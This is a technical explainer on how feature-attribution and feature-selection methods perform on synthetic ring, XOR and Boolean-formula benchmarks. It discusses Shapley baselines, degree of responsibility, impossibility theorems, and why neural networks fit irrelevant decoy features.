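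Changing the definition of absence can reverse the ranking. If absent features take random values from across the square, and ρ is again 0.35, the average score is −0.0131 when both features are absent. Fixing *x*₀ at 0.35 barely raises it, to −0.0125, because a random *x*₁ usually moves the point away from the circle. Fixing *x*₁ at 0 instead raises it to −0.0071. The Shapley values are therefore 29% of the total for *x*₀ and 71% for *x*₁, compared with 100% and 0% when the baseline was the centre.

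Averaging over a dataset can hide such errors. The two features swap roles at the point (0, ρ), and the ring's symmetry gives them equal average scores. Passemiers and colleagues grade a ranking built from such averages, so the ranking could put both ring features on top even if many individual explanations leave one of them out.

### Which features matter to a single prediction?

The target depends on two features, but a single prediction may depend on only one of them. For a RING point with *X*₀ = 0.98, for example, *X*₀ alone determines the label, so an explanation of that prediction should arguably leave out *X*₁. At (ρ, 0), neither feature determines the label alone, so both belong in the explanation.

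Definitions of which features count are easier to compare on functions with on/off inputs. One definition counts a feature if changing it alone would change the output. Another uses minimal sufficient sets, the smallest groups of features whose values fix the output whatever the others are. The middle columns below show the results for AND, OR and XOR from Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*. The last column gives a third measure, the degree of responsibility, which the next paragraphs explain.

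| Function and inputs | Features that flip the output alone | Minimal sufficient sets | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND, both on | Each | Both together | 1 and 1 |
| AND, one on | The one that is off | The one that is off | 1 for off, 0 for on |
| AND, both off | Neither | Either one | ½ and ½ |
| OR, both on | Neither | Either one | ½ and ½ |
| OR, one on | The one that is on | The one that is on | 1 for on, 0 for off |
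| OR, both off | Each | Both together | 1 and 1 |
| XOR, any inputs | Each | Both together | 1 and 1 |

The definitions disagree when the inputs are redundant, as when both inputs to OR are on. Either input alone would turn the output on, so neither is necessary. Naming one input gives a complete reason for the output, while naming both lists every input that could serve as a reason. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) counts a feature as relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, so both inputs count.

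Shapley values do not follow this definition. Suppose the first input to AND is off and the second is on, so the output is off. The first input alone determines the output, so the second belongs to no minimal sufficient set. If absent inputs are on or off with equal probability, the Shapley values are −3/8 for the first and +1/8 for the second. The second value is positive because knowing only that the second input is on makes an "on" output more likely, even though that input made no difference to this output.

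XOR with two inputs has none of these ambiguities. Changing either input flips the output, and neither input determines it alone, so both features are relevant to every prediction under every definition in the table. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) sets the true importance of each at 0.5 because both are necessary. Two-input XOR is therefore a fair test for attribution methods, since missing either feature is an error under all of these definitions. However, XOR has the same entries in the table as AND with both inputs on, so even a perfect attribution doesn't show how the features combine. Ambiguity can also return with more inputs. Schwenke and Atzmueller define XOR as true when exactly one input is on, so when three are on, any two of them are enough to explain why the output is off.

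### Testing methods on truth tables

In *Evaluation of Post-hoc XAI Approaches Through Synthetic Tabular Data*, Tritscher, Ring and colleagues (2020) tested eight attribution methods on known functions of on/off features. According to the University of Würzburg's *XAI Evaluation Datasets* page, each dataset has 12 such features and contains every possible combination exactly once, for a total of 2¹² = 4,096 rows. In the XOR dataset, the label is the XOR of the first two features, and the other ten have no effect on it. Each row comes with a list of its relevant features, which are those whose values are decisive for the operation they feed into. For example, when AND receives one on input and one off input, only the off input is relevant.

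A network was trained on each dataset until it labelled every row correctly, and the method was scored by how often its top-ranked features exactly matched the row's list of relevant features. Each dataset contains every possible input, so the network cannot go wrong on new ones. This removes much of the doubt about whether a mismatch comes from the method or the network, because a network that labels every row correctly must depend on both XOR features.

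The University of Würzburg's *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a short account of the study, reports that many of the methods failed to explain XOR faithfully. Most methods did better on functions built from AND and OR, but their scores fell steadily as those functions grew more complex.

*Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly, 2025) repeats the test and publishes scores for each method. It also introduces a new method, B-ReX, which masks blocks of features, checks which combinations change the output, and then divides the important blocks into smaller ones. The table gives the percentage of rows in which the top-ranked features exactly matched the list. The last column is for a four-feature function that is on when two separate XORs are both on.

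| Method | AND | OR | XOR | XOR AND XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 99.2 | 98.6 | 100 | 63.8 |
| DeepLIFT | 95.8 | 80.6 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| Shapley values | 88.0 | 87.8 | 69.2 | 53.6 |
| Saliency | 84.2 | 74.2 | 68.4 | 77.4 |
| Input×gradient | 13.6 | 64.2 | 19.8 | 31.4 |
| KernelSHAP | 6.8 | 5.4 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

(DeepLIFT passes differences from the baseline backwards through the network, layer by layer. Ancona and colleagues found that it usually comes close to integrated gradients.)

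A random pair of features would match the XOR list in 1 row out of 66, or 1.5%, so KernelSHAP was barely better than chance. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of feature sets, but the method listed as "Shapley values" scored 67 points higher on XOR. A gap that big between two versions of the same quantity must come mostly from how the software computes it. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues ran all the existing methods at the default settings of one software library, and they note that Shapley estimates for XOR are very sensitive to the sampling.

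The definition of an absent feature may matter just as much. If absent features take random values, exact Shapley values for the XOR function give both relevant features a score of magnitude ¼ and every decoy a score of zero, in every row. If absent features are instead set to "off", the exact values never give credit to both relevant features. When both are on, adding the first turns the output on and adding the second turns it off again, so each feature's average contribution is zero. When only one is on, it gets all the credit, and when both are off, neither gets any. Shapley values can therefore identify both relevant features in XOR, but a common choice of baseline makes them fail.

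A perfect score on 4,096 rows also doesn't fully determine how the network behaves. Gradients depend on how the output changes between "off" and "on", where the dataset has no rows, and Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues suggest that gradients partly reflect how the network fills in that space. Even at the rows, a decoy can slightly shift the network's numerical output without changing the label. A gradient method that ranks a decoy highly may therefore be describing a real slope in the network, which the test would count as an error. For methods that use only the rows, it is much easier to tell whether the method or the network is responsible for an error.

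### Responsibility instead of decisiveness

Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues object to the rule that a feature must be decisive. By this rule neither input to OR would count when both are on, although they are the reason the output is on. They replace the yes/no rule with the degree of responsibility, a measure from the theory of causation:

responsibility = 1 / (*k* + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other features that must change, without altering the output, before the output depends on the feature in question. A feature that can flip the output on its own has *k* = 0 and a responsibility of 1. When both inputs to OR are on, the output depends on one only after the other is switched off, so *k* = 1 and each has a responsibility of 1/2. With ten inputs to OR, all on, *k* = 9 and each has a responsibility of 1/10. If no such set of changes exists, the responsibility is 0.

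For their main experiment, they generated random formulas with 3 to 10 features, ten for each size, and padded the inputs to 12 features with decoys. One group of formulas used only AND and OR, and the other also allowed NOT and XOR. They trained a fully connected network to 100% accuracy on each formula and explained all 4,096 rows. They compared the attribution scores with the true responsibilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when both divide the total among the features in the same proportions and grows as the proportions move further apart.

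For ten-feature formulas that allowed XOR, the average divergence was 0.072 for B-ReX, 0.105 for integrated gradients, 0.109 for DeepLIFT, 0.122 for saliency, 0.269 for Shapley values, 0.303 for KernelSHAP and 0.342 for input×gradient. With only AND and OR, Shapley values improved to 0.175 and integrated gradients to 0.075. When XOR was allowed, the divergence for Shapley values rose from 0.139 with three features to 0.269 with ten, while the divergence for saliency hardly changed.

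B-ReX's lead is weaker evidence than it looks because the experiment grades every method on how well it matches degrees of responsibility, which B-ReX is designed to estimate. Shapley values and gradients measure other things. On the earlier test, which uses a standard that B-ReX was not built for, it had the highest score on the single operations but came third on the pair of XORs, behind saliency and DeepLIFT. The new measure also loses some of the information that degrees of responsibility add. The divergence compares proportions, so it treats responsibilities of 1 and 1 the same as ½ and ½ and can't distinguish two inputs that are both necessary from two that are redundant.

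Schwenke and Atzmueller ran a larger test, with 14 methods on 21 datasets built from AND, OR and XOR. They used two kinds of network that are common for images and text, and their main results come from networks that were 100% accurate on held-out data. They included decoys and counted a failure whenever a needed feature scored below the highest-scoring decoy. This allows for redundancy because the test covers only features in the minimal sufficient sets. With both classes weighted equally, integrated gradients had the lowest failure rate at 26% of inputs, KernelSHAP failed on 45%, and the worst method failed on 53%. No method was reliable in any scenario, and all did poorly on datasets that contained XOR.

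If anything, these failure rates are too low, because Schwenke and Atzmueller tried three interpretations of negative scores and kept the one that suited each method best. A negative score can mean either that a feature counts against the label or that it is unimportant. But outscoring the highest of several decoys is a demanding standard, and they found signs that decoys slightly affected the numerical output even of accurate networks.

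### The impossibility theorems

In the ring example, a feature with a score of zero could still change the label. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this kind of mistake is always possible for a large group of methods, those that are both complete and linear. A method is linear if, when a function is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own part of the sum. Integrated gradients and SHAP are complete and linear, while saliency is not complete.

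Two functions of one feature illustrate the idea, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Function A is 0 everywhere, so it ignores the feature. Function B falls in a straight line from 0 at the baseline to −0.2 at 0.8, then rises with a slope of 1, returning to 0 at the input. A complete method must give the feature a score of *f*(1) − *f*(0), which is 0 for both functions, even though A is flat near the input and B is steep. The same construction works in the proof for any two behaviours near the input, because changing the function farther away can give the score any chosen value.

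The main theorem states the consequence for a user who sees only the attribution and has to decide which of two behaviours the model has near the input. Sensitivity is the probability of correctly detecting the second behaviour, and specificity is the probability of correctly recognising the first, each taken for the least favourable model. Whatever rule the user follows,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

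Someone who uses an attribution method to find out whether the model responds to a feature near a given input, or whether raising the feature would raise the output, has no guarantee of doing better than a coin toss.

The theorem assumes that the feature is continuous, or at least takes more than a few distinct values, and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to contain the bent functions, which is true of large enough networks of piecewise linear units.

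Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient distinguishes a flat function from a steep one if the neighbourhood is small enough. For example, it distinguishes A from B, whose slopes at the input are 0 and 1. Sarpong and Commey's summary of the impossibility result, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, is therefore too broad. Over a wider neighbourhood, however, the gradient can also fail, as it does on the ring.

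The theorem concerns the least favourable model, which might never occur in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also examined a simple family of functions, *ax*ⁿ − *x* with a random *a*. They showed that under mild conditions a complete and linear method gets the direction of the slope wrong more than a quarter of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of five real tabular datasets and three image datasets. In almost every case, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at identifying whether a feature should go up or down and whether the output was sensitive to it. Gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images.

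The theorems matter less for ring and XOR targets than their paper's title suggests. They don't cover the truth-table datasets, because an on/off feature has only two values. They do apply to networks trained on the datasets of Passemiers and colleagues, whose features are continuous. Someone who already knew that a network computed the ring formula would have only one possible model to consider and nothing to infer. But without knowing what the network has learned, a researcher can't treat a decoy's zero score at one point as proof that the network ignores the decoy near that point.

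The theorems also don't explain why XOR is difficult. The functions in the proof are sums of one-feature functions, with no interactions, so the same problem would arise with the simplest additive target.

The task in the benchmark is also easier than the one in the theorems, because it combines scores from many points to find which features affect the output anywhere in the data. Function B's score is zero when the feature is 1 but −0.2 when the feature is 0.8. With a fixed baseline, a complete method gives a one-feature function a score of zero at every input only if the function is constant. Averaging the absolute scores over the data would therefore distinguish B from A, even though a single score at the wrong point cannot.

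## What happened when rings and XORs were hidden among irrelevant features?

Applying an attribution method to a known formula tests only the method. A network that has to learn the target from examples may also come to depend on the wrong features, and this risk grows with the number of irrelevant features, or decoys. With fewer than ten decoys and plenty of data, networks usually learn ring and XOR targets, and most methods identify the right features. Most methods fail to do so when there are hundreds of decoys and 1,000 data points.

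### A few decoys

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, built the best-known tests with few decoys. Each data point has ten features, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the XOR dataset, the first two features set the probability of a positive label. *Parameter Averaging for Feature Ranking* (2022), which reuses the data with 10,000 points for training and 10,000 for testing, gives the formula as

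*P*(*Y* = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(*x*₁*x*₂))

The probability of a positive label is 73% at the point (1, −1) and 27% at (1, 1), so points whose two features have opposite signs are usually positive. In the "orange skin" dataset, *x*₁² + *x*₂² + *x*₃² + *x*₄² − 4 replaces the product of the two features.

Chen and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on each dataset and explained its predictions with six methods. Four of them were saliency, input×gradient, DeepLIFT and KernelSHAP. The fifth, LIME, fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs around the point in question. The sixth was their own method, L2X, which trains a second network to pick the few features that carry the most information about the first network's output. On orange skin, all six were close to optimal. On XOR, DeepLIFT, KernelSHAP and L2X did best. (KernelSHAP had barely beaten chance on the XOR truth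 table of Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues, which is another sign of how much its results depend on the set-up.)

For each data point in these results, Chen and colleagues took the median rank of the relevant features, which is a lenient measure for orange skin because it has four of them. A perfect ranking puts them in places 1 to 4, with a median of 2.5. A ranking that puts them in places 1, 2, 3 and 10 has the same median, although it places one relevant feature below every decoy. XOR has only two relevant features, so the median equals the average and any miss makes it worse.

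Chen and colleagues write that they can "safely assume" from the error rate that the network found the important features and ignored the noise. The labels are so random that even an ideal classifier would be right on only about 63% of the XOR points. A network that comes close to that figure must have learned the product, but a slight dependence on a decoy would hardly change its error rate. It is therefore reasonable to assume that the network relied mainly on the important features, but the error rate doesn't prove that it ignored the decoys completely.

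Wojtas and Chen (2020), in *Feature Importance Ranking for Deep Learning*, also used ten features, but only 512 training examples. One of their targets is an XOR-like rule on three features with four classes. Another is a shell, in which the positive points have a sum of squares between 9 and 16 over four features. They compared ten methods by whether the top five features included all the relevant ones in each of five training runs. On the shell, every method succeeded except LASSO, which is linear. On the XOR target, six of the ten succeeded, including random forests. One of the four that failed ranks features by a network's average gradient. If that average keeps the signs, it would be near zero on XOR, because the gradient for one feature changes sign depending on the value of another. Allowing five picks out of ten is lenient, but a random choice would include all three XOR features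 only 8% of the time.

### The benchmark with up to 2,046 decoys

Passemiers and colleagues diluted the relevant features much further. Their RING and XOR datasets come in eleven sizes, doubling from 2 to 2,048 features. RING+XOR and RING+XOR+SUM each come in ten sizes, starting at 4 and 6 features respectively. Every dataset has 1,000 data points, so the largest have about half a data point per feature, compared with 1,000 per feature in the training set of *Parameter Averaging for Feature Ranking*.

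In each of the six training runs at a given size, the researchers set aside a fifth of the training points, which left about 667 for fitting the weights. They stopped training once the error on the set-aside points had not improved for five passes through the data.

They then ranked the features with methods of three kinds. They applied ten attribution methods to the standard network, using the points left out of training. These included DeepLIFT and the five methods from the previous section, with Shapley values estimated by sampling. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over 50 noisy copies of the input. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution change how the gradient passes back through the units. Feature permutation shuffles one feature's values among the data points and records how much the output changes. Where a method needed a baseline, they used zero, which was the centre of the square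 because they had rescaled the features to run from −1 to 1.

The second kind of method selects features while it trains its own predictor:

- A random forest, here of 500 trees, scores a feature by the total fall in Gini impurity from all the cuts on it, averaged over the trees. TreeSHAP computes Shapley values for the same forest.
- LassoNet is a network with an extra direct connection from each input to the output. A penalty pushes these connections towards zero, and a feature whose direct connection reaches zero drops out of the whole network. LassoNet tests on held-out data to decide how many features to keep.
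- CancelOut multiplies each input by a learned weight before it enters the network. Passemiers and colleagues tried two versions, which differ in the function that produces the weights.
- FSNet and the Concrete Autoencoder learn to pass on only a fixed number of features.
- DeepPINK makes a fake copy of each feature and checks whether the network prefers the original.

The third kind ranks features without a predictor. Mutual information scores each feature on its own. The mRMR method ("minimum redundancy maximum relevance") adds features one at a time, choosing the one that has the most mutual information with the label and the least with the features already chosen. Relief compares each point with its nearest neighbours, using all the features together.

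The best-*p* score is the percentage of the *p* relevant features that appear in the top *p* places. The best-2*p* score is the percentage that appear in the top 2*p* places. Passemiers and colleagues averaged each score over the six runs, then over all the sizes of a dataset.

These results appeared in a preprint in April 2023 and, with many runs updated, in an article in December 2024. No later study seems to have tested newer methods on the four datasets, so the scores apply to the methods of that time.

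### What guessing would score

Averages over so many sizes are hard to read without knowing what a random ranking would get. The plots in the article mark that level, but the table of averages does not. It is easy to work out. With *m* features in total, a random ranking puts any given feature in the top *p* with probability *p*/*m*. For RING and XOR, *p* is 2, so the expected score is 100% with 2 features, 50% with 4, 25% with 8 and so on, and the average over the eleven sizes is

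(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/1,024) / 11 = 18.2%

Half of this comes from the smallest size, where there are no decoys and every ranking scores 100%. The same calculation gives 20.0% for RING+XOR and 25.0% for RING+XOR+SUM.

The table gives the best-*p* scores. The methods rank in much the same order by their best-2*p* scores, for which guessing would average 27% to 35%.

| Method | RING | XOR | RING+XOR | RING+XOR+SUM |
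|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten attribution methods (range) | 29.5–34.1 | 55.3–57.6 | 32.9–35.8 | 52.5–54.7 |
| Random forest | 100 | 54.5 | 88.8 | 85.3 |
| TreeSHAP | 100 | 40.2 | 81.7 | 78.3 |
| LassoNet | 34.8 | 81.8 | 44.6 | 64.2 |
| CancelOut (sigmoid) | 34.1 | 60.6 | 37.5 | 55.8 |
| CancelOut (softmax) | 26.5 | 31.8 | 24.6 | 40.3 |
| DeepPINK | 21.2 | 34.1 | 21.2 | 48.3 |
| FSNet | 20.5 | 18.2 | 21.2 | 25.3 |
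| Concrete Autoencoder | 19.7 | 22.7 | 19.2 | 25.8 |
| Mutual information | 92.6 | 18.2 | 39.6 | 40.8 |
| mRMR | 100 | 11.4 | 81.7 | 74.7 |
| Relief | 40.2 | 72.7 | 37.1 | 43.9 |
| *Random ranking* | *18.2* | *18.2* | *20.0* | *25.0* |

Scores from random rankings would vary around these levels. On RING and XOR, the standard deviation of the average is about 2 points if the six runs give unrelated rankings and nearly 5 points if they all give the same one. The actual figure lies between these, because any two runs share most of their data. Given this variation, FSNet and the Concrete Autoencoder, both designed to select features, were at or close to chance on all four targets. DeepPINK was close to chance on RING and RING+XOR. A score of 20% here means that the method did no better than chance, not that it identified a fifth of the relevant features.

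The ten attribution methods beat chance in every case, though by less than their raw scores suggest. If scores were rescaled so that guessing is 0 and a perfect ranking is 100, the methods would score about 14 to 19 on RING, 45 to 48 on XOR, 16 to 20 on RING+XOR and 37 to 40 on RING+XOR+SUM.

### The ring

Random forests, TreeSHAP and mRMR ranked both ring features highest at every feature count, even with 2,046 decoys. Mutual information did the same up to 1,024 features. Each ring feature alone carries a signal of about 0.13 bit, which all of these methods can use to find it.

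The attribution methods stopped finding the ring features reliably after only a few irrelevant features were added. The ten methods averaged between 29.5% and 34.1%, and a method that found both ring features among 2, 4 and 8 features but guessed at larger sizes would average 29.5%. The networks had learned very little at the larger sizes. Passemiers and colleagues measured prediction on held-out points by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a model scores a random positive point above a random negative one. Guessing gives 50%, and with more than 32 features every model except the random forest was close to that. At more than half of the sizes, then, the attribution methods were applied to a network that had not learned the ring, so their failure to name the ring features there is weak evidence against them.

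The forest's perfect score is also less straightforward than it looks, because by default the software considers only a random sample of features at each cut, about 45 out of 2,048. A given ring feature is therefore available for the first cut in only about 11 of the 500 trees, and only decoys are available at most cuts. *Conditional Inference Trees and Forests for Feature Selection* (Milletich, Downes and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on other artificial data, with 250 data points and 100 to 1,000 features, of which 1 to 10 were informative. Random forests made only 8.4% of their cuts on informative features. A different kind of forest made 33.2% of its cuts on informative features with random sampling, and 91.7% when it considered every feature.

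A forest can make most of its cuts on decoys and still rank the relevant features first, because it makes few cuts on any one decoy and these lower the impurity only a little, while a cut on a ring feature lowers it a lot whenever that feature is available. On RING, the forest's predictions got worse as the number of decoys grew, although its ranking stayed perfect. So a best-*p* score of 100% shows that the ranking matched the target, but the model's output may still have depended on many decoys.

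### XOR

The order changes on XOR. LassoNet scored 81.8%, or 9/11, because it ranked both XOR features on top in all six runs at each of the nine sizes up to 512 features, and found neither in any run with 1,024 or 2,048. Its predictions followed the same pattern, with an area under the ROC curve above 90% up to 512 features.

The attribution methods probably behaved similarly. A method that was perfect up to 64 features and picked at random beyond that would score 54.8%, a little below their actual scores of 55.3% to 57.6%. Passemiers and colleagues also report that most methods dropped sharply from 128 features on. Allowing twice as many places raised the scores by less than 2 points, so the XOR features that a method missed were usually well below the cut-off, among the decoys.

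The ten attribution methods had very similar results. Each had 132 chances to place a relevant feature correctly (eleven sizes, six runs and two relevant features), and on XOR the best method placed 3 more than the worst. The previous section showed that these methods can score the same prediction very differently, so the most likely reason they succeed and fail together is the network they all explain. The similarity doesn't prove this, because averaging absolute scores over many points removes some of the differences between methods, and the methods could all share a fault.

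In *Post-Hoc Feature Selection Layer for Neural Networks Interpretability*, Suwa, Silva and Grisci (2026) used an XOR dataset with 500 data points and 50 on/off features, two of them relevant. The network reached an accuracy of 0.999, and all the attribution methods they tried, including integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and ablation, ranked the two relevant features first in each of 11 training runs. Setting those two features to zero ruined the network's accuracy, so the network did use them. The order of the other features was almost unrelated from one run to the next, as expected for irrelevant features. This success is consistent with the results of Passemiers and colleagues, whose networks also did well in the range that includes 50 features. On/off features also make XOR easier, because a network doesn't have to find the threshold at one half.

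Methods that look for signal in single features failed on XOR, where no feature is informative alone. Mutual information scored 18.2%, exactly the chance level, and mRMR, which had been perfect on the ring, scored only 11.4%. The below-chance score may be due to how the results were counted. The preprint gives mRMR 12.5%, which is 15 correct placements out of 120. The article's 11.4% is 15 out of 132, so the article may have counted one missing size as zero.

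The random forest's own feature ranking scored 54.5% and TreeSHAP's scored 40.2%. Both rankings come from the same model, so the gap must come from how each method scores features. But the higher score doesn't show that the forest's own ranking was more faithful. The forest's output likely depended heavily on decoys after so many cuts on them, and if so, TreeSHAP may have scored lower because it described that dependence correctly.

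Relief did well, at 72.7%, because it compares each point with its nearest neighbours, which depend on both XOR features at once. With many decoys, however, the neighbours stop being informative, and Relief fails even though it involves no network. The distance between two points adds up the differences in all the features, so the two relevant ones soon make up a tiny share of it. Passemiers and colleagues compared the distances between points of the same class with those between points of different classes, and with 256 features they could no longer clearly tell the two distributions apart.

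These failures occurred even though 1,000 points contain enough information to identify the relevant features. There are about 2.1 million pairs among 2,048 features. If we applied the XOR rule to every pair, the right pair would match all 1,000 labels. A wrong pair would match about 50%, and even the best of the wrong pairs would probably match less than 60%. This search requires knowing the form of the rule, but other methods have found the relevant features without that knowledge on smaller tables. In the XOR test by Athanasakis and colleagues, a randomised selection method found exactly the two relevant features every time, as did BaHSIC. The next section covers why the networks fail when the data are sufficient.

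### The combined targets

RING+XOR was meant to be harder for methods that evaluate only a few features at a time, but random forests (88.8%), TreeSHAP and mRMR (both 81.7%) again did far better than the rest. mRMR's score is surprising because it failed on plain XOR. If it had found only the two ring features and picked the others at random, it would have averaged about 58%, so it must have found XOR features too. It could have detected them from the weak signal that the raised cutoff gives each XOR feature on its own.

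Mutual information used the same kind of signal but scored only 39.6%, 42 points below mRMR. The gap is more likely to come from how each method estimates mutual information from 1,000 points than from mRMR's redundancy term, because the features are independent and there is no redundancy to remove. For mRMR, Passemiers and colleagues divided each feature into 20 bins, while the software they used for plain mutual information estimates it from nearest neighbours, which is noisier. The plain ring's signal was strong enough to detect despite the noise, but in RING+XOR the ring is narrower and many positive points lie outside it, so a ring feature gives only about 0.04 bit of information.

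The combined target was about as hard for networks as the ring alone. The attribution methods scored 32.9% to 35.8%. With 256 or more features, every method was close to random except mRMR, LassoNet and the two forest rankings, and LassoNet was also close to random at 1,024. Only the random forest still found more than 80% of the relevant features at the largest sizes. No other method, including TreeSHAP and mRMR, did as well with more than about 16 features in total.

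In RING+XOR+SUM, the two sum features are easier for a network to find. The attribution methods' scores rose to between 52.5% and 54.7%, though the chance level is also higher, at 25.0%. LassoNet's score rose to 64.2%, helped by its direct linear connections. Prediction was harder, partly because the sum includes random noise. Even with no decoys, no model reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.85, but performance fell more gradually than on the other targets as decoys were added.

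The networks tended to find the target's XOR features, the forests and mRMR found the ring features, and most methods found the sum. Two methods with similar scores may therefore have found different features, and a researcher who ran only one of them would see only part of the rule. The random forest came closest to finding all the relevant features, ranking 85.3% of them in its top six and 90.8% in its top twelve.

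Passemiers and colleagues repeated the tests with 250 and 500 data points, and the forests, mRMR and LassoNet again did better than the other methods. They also ran the methods on a fifth artificial dataset with correlated features and on 11 real datasets.

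## Why do neural networks fit the training data with irrelevant features?

When an attribution method ranks decoys above the features in the target, the cause may be either the method or the network. In the benchmark of Passemiers and colleagues, most of the evidence points to the network. Ten attribution methods that work in quite different ways scored nearly the same, and on the wider tables the network they explained predicted held-out points little better than chance. If a network has learned nothing about the target, its output depends about equally on relevant features and decoys. Even a perfectly faithful method would then rank the relevant features at random and score about the same as guessing.

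The choice of baseline and the averaging of scores do not seem to explain the methods' failures, though the ten methods could still share another fault. Saliency and feature permutation use no baseline, yet they did no better than integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, ablation and Shapley values, which all used the centre of the square. All ten rankings depended on the same averaging of absolute scores. If that averaging failed whenever there were many decoys, it should have failed on both targets at the same number of columns. Instead, the average scores suggest that the methods still found the XOR features among 64 columns but lost the ring features after about 8.

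Even if all ten methods share a fault, a decoy can get a positive average score only if the network has some connection to it. If every weight leading from a decoy into the network were exactly zero, the gradient for that decoy would be zero and removing or shuffling it would change nothing, so all ten methods would give it a score of zero. The methods could still exaggerate a faint dependence on a decoy and rank it above a feature that matters more, and the benchmark does not rule this out.

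In the preprint of their study, Passemiers and colleagues trained the standard network with a penalty on large weights that was a thousand times stronger than in the article. From the preprint to the article, the best-*p* scores of all ten methods rose on RING and XOR and fell on RING+XOR+SUM. The changes were small, from 1 to 10 points, but they are one more piece of evidence that the scores mostly reflect the network that the methods share.

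The preprint calls this a "chicken-and-egg problem". People use attribution to find out which features matter, but the result is useful only if the network has already learned to rely on those features.

### Fitting pure noise

To see how easily a network can rely on decoys, Passemiers and colleagues trained their standard network on 1,000 points whose features and labels were all random, so no feature was relevant. With 64 features, the network learned to label every point correctly.

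Counting the network's weights helps explain this result. With *m* features, the number of weights is

*W* = 16*m* + 305

With *m* input features, the network has 16*m* + 305 adjustable numbers. The 16*m* are the weights from the inputs to the 16 units of the first hidden layer. The other 305 are the 256 weights between the two hidden layers, the 16 weights into the output unit, and one constant for each of the 33 units. With 64 features, the network has 1,329 adjustable numbers and only 1,000 labels to match. With 2,048 features, it has 33,073 adjustable numbers.

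This count is only a rule of thumb. A classifier only has to put each point on the correct side of the boundary, not hit an exact value, and the network was already overfitting badly with 32 features and 817 weights. A more careful measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points for which a type of classifier can produce every possible labelling. For a linear classifier with *m* features, it is at most *m* + 1, or 65 with 64 features. For piecewise linear networks with *W* weights and *L* layers, it can grow at least as fast as *WL* log(*W*/*L*). This formula leaves out a constant factor, so we can't use it to predict that 64 features are enough to fit 1,000 points, but it shows why adding features raises the risk of overfitting much faster for a network than for a linear model.

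(Passemiers and colleagues also point out that the trouble starts near √1,000, or about 32 features, which matches a published rule for the best number of features. But that rule is for relevant features that are strongly correlated, and these columns are irrelevant and independent, so the match may be a coincidence.)

On the widest tables, a network can fit noise without its hidden layers. The main benchmark had about 667 points for fitting the weights. A weighted sum of 1,024 random columns can match any set of labels on 667 points exactly, because it has more weights than points.

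In the noise-only table, a network that labels every point correctly must be using decoys, so an explanation that names decoys is faithful. A network can also fit the labels with decoys when the XOR features are present. A low best-*p* score may therefore come from an accurate explanation of a network that learned to use decoys.

The noise control does not prove that this happened in the benchmark, because the researchers ran it without the early stopping they used in the main experiment. The networks that produced the published scores were therefore less overfitted than the one in the control, and some may have given nearly the same output for every point. But a ranking depends only on the relative size of the scores, so even a faint dependence on decoys determines the order if the dependence on the relevant features is just as faint.

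### Different settings and different networks

Tuning its settings left the standard network only slightly better than guessing. Passemiers and colleagues ran an automated search over the number and size of the layers, the activation function, the learning rate, the batch size, the optimiser, the strength of the weight penalty and several other ways to reduce overfitting. They gave the search 12 hours per dataset and list the best settings for 128 and for 2,048 features. The tuned network's area under the ROC curve was 0.570 on RING and 0.576 on XOR, where guessing gives 0.5. Some of that small advantage may be luck, since the best of many trials tends to look better than it is.

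The search covered ordinary networks, which keep every input connected. LassoNet, which can disconnect inputs, did far better on XOR, and in the noise test it did not fit the random labels even with 2,048 features. Passemiers and colleagues think this is likely because LassoNet uses held-out data to choose how many features to keep. In pure noise, keeping features does not improve predictions on held-out data. The standard network also had held-out data, but used it only to decide when to stop training.

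However, a network can resist noise and still miss the signal. FSNet also did not fit the noise, but with 32 or more features it failed to fit XOR too. Passemiers and colleagues suspect that their version of FSNet destroyed the signal by squeezing the whole input into four numbers. DeepPINK fitted the noise perfectly with 128 features, and the sigmoid version of CancelOut was only slightly more resistant than the standard network. LassoNet itself did poorly on the ring, so choosing features on held-out data doesn't help much if training never picks up the signal.

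### Learners that ignore which column is which

Ordinary networks can also be expected to struggle with decoys for a more general reason, which is rotational invariance. If each data point is a position in a space with one axis per feature, a learning algorithm is rotationally invariant when rotating the training and test points together around the origin leaves its predictions unchanged. The rotation preserves the distances between points but makes each new column a mixture of the old ones, so a rule that used two columns may now involve all of them. The original table is exactly as hard for such an algorithm to learn as the rotated one, so the algorithm gains nothing from the rule using only two columns.

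Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, proved what this costs. For any rotationally invariant algorithm, there is a task with a single relevant feature, where the label is 1 if that feature is above some threshold and 0 otherwise, that requires at least on the order of

*m*/ε

training examples to reach an error of ε or less with high probability. Here *m* is again the number of features, ε is any fixed error below 1/8, and "high probability" means more than 99%. A good feature selection algorithm needs a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of *m*.

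Networks trained by backpropagation are rotationally invariant if their initial weights come from a distribution that is the same in every direction, such as independent draws from a bell curve. Decision trees that split on one feature at a time are not rotationally invariant, and neither are models with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights and tends to set many of them to exactly zero. The more common L2 penalty, on the sum of squared weights, treats all directions alike.

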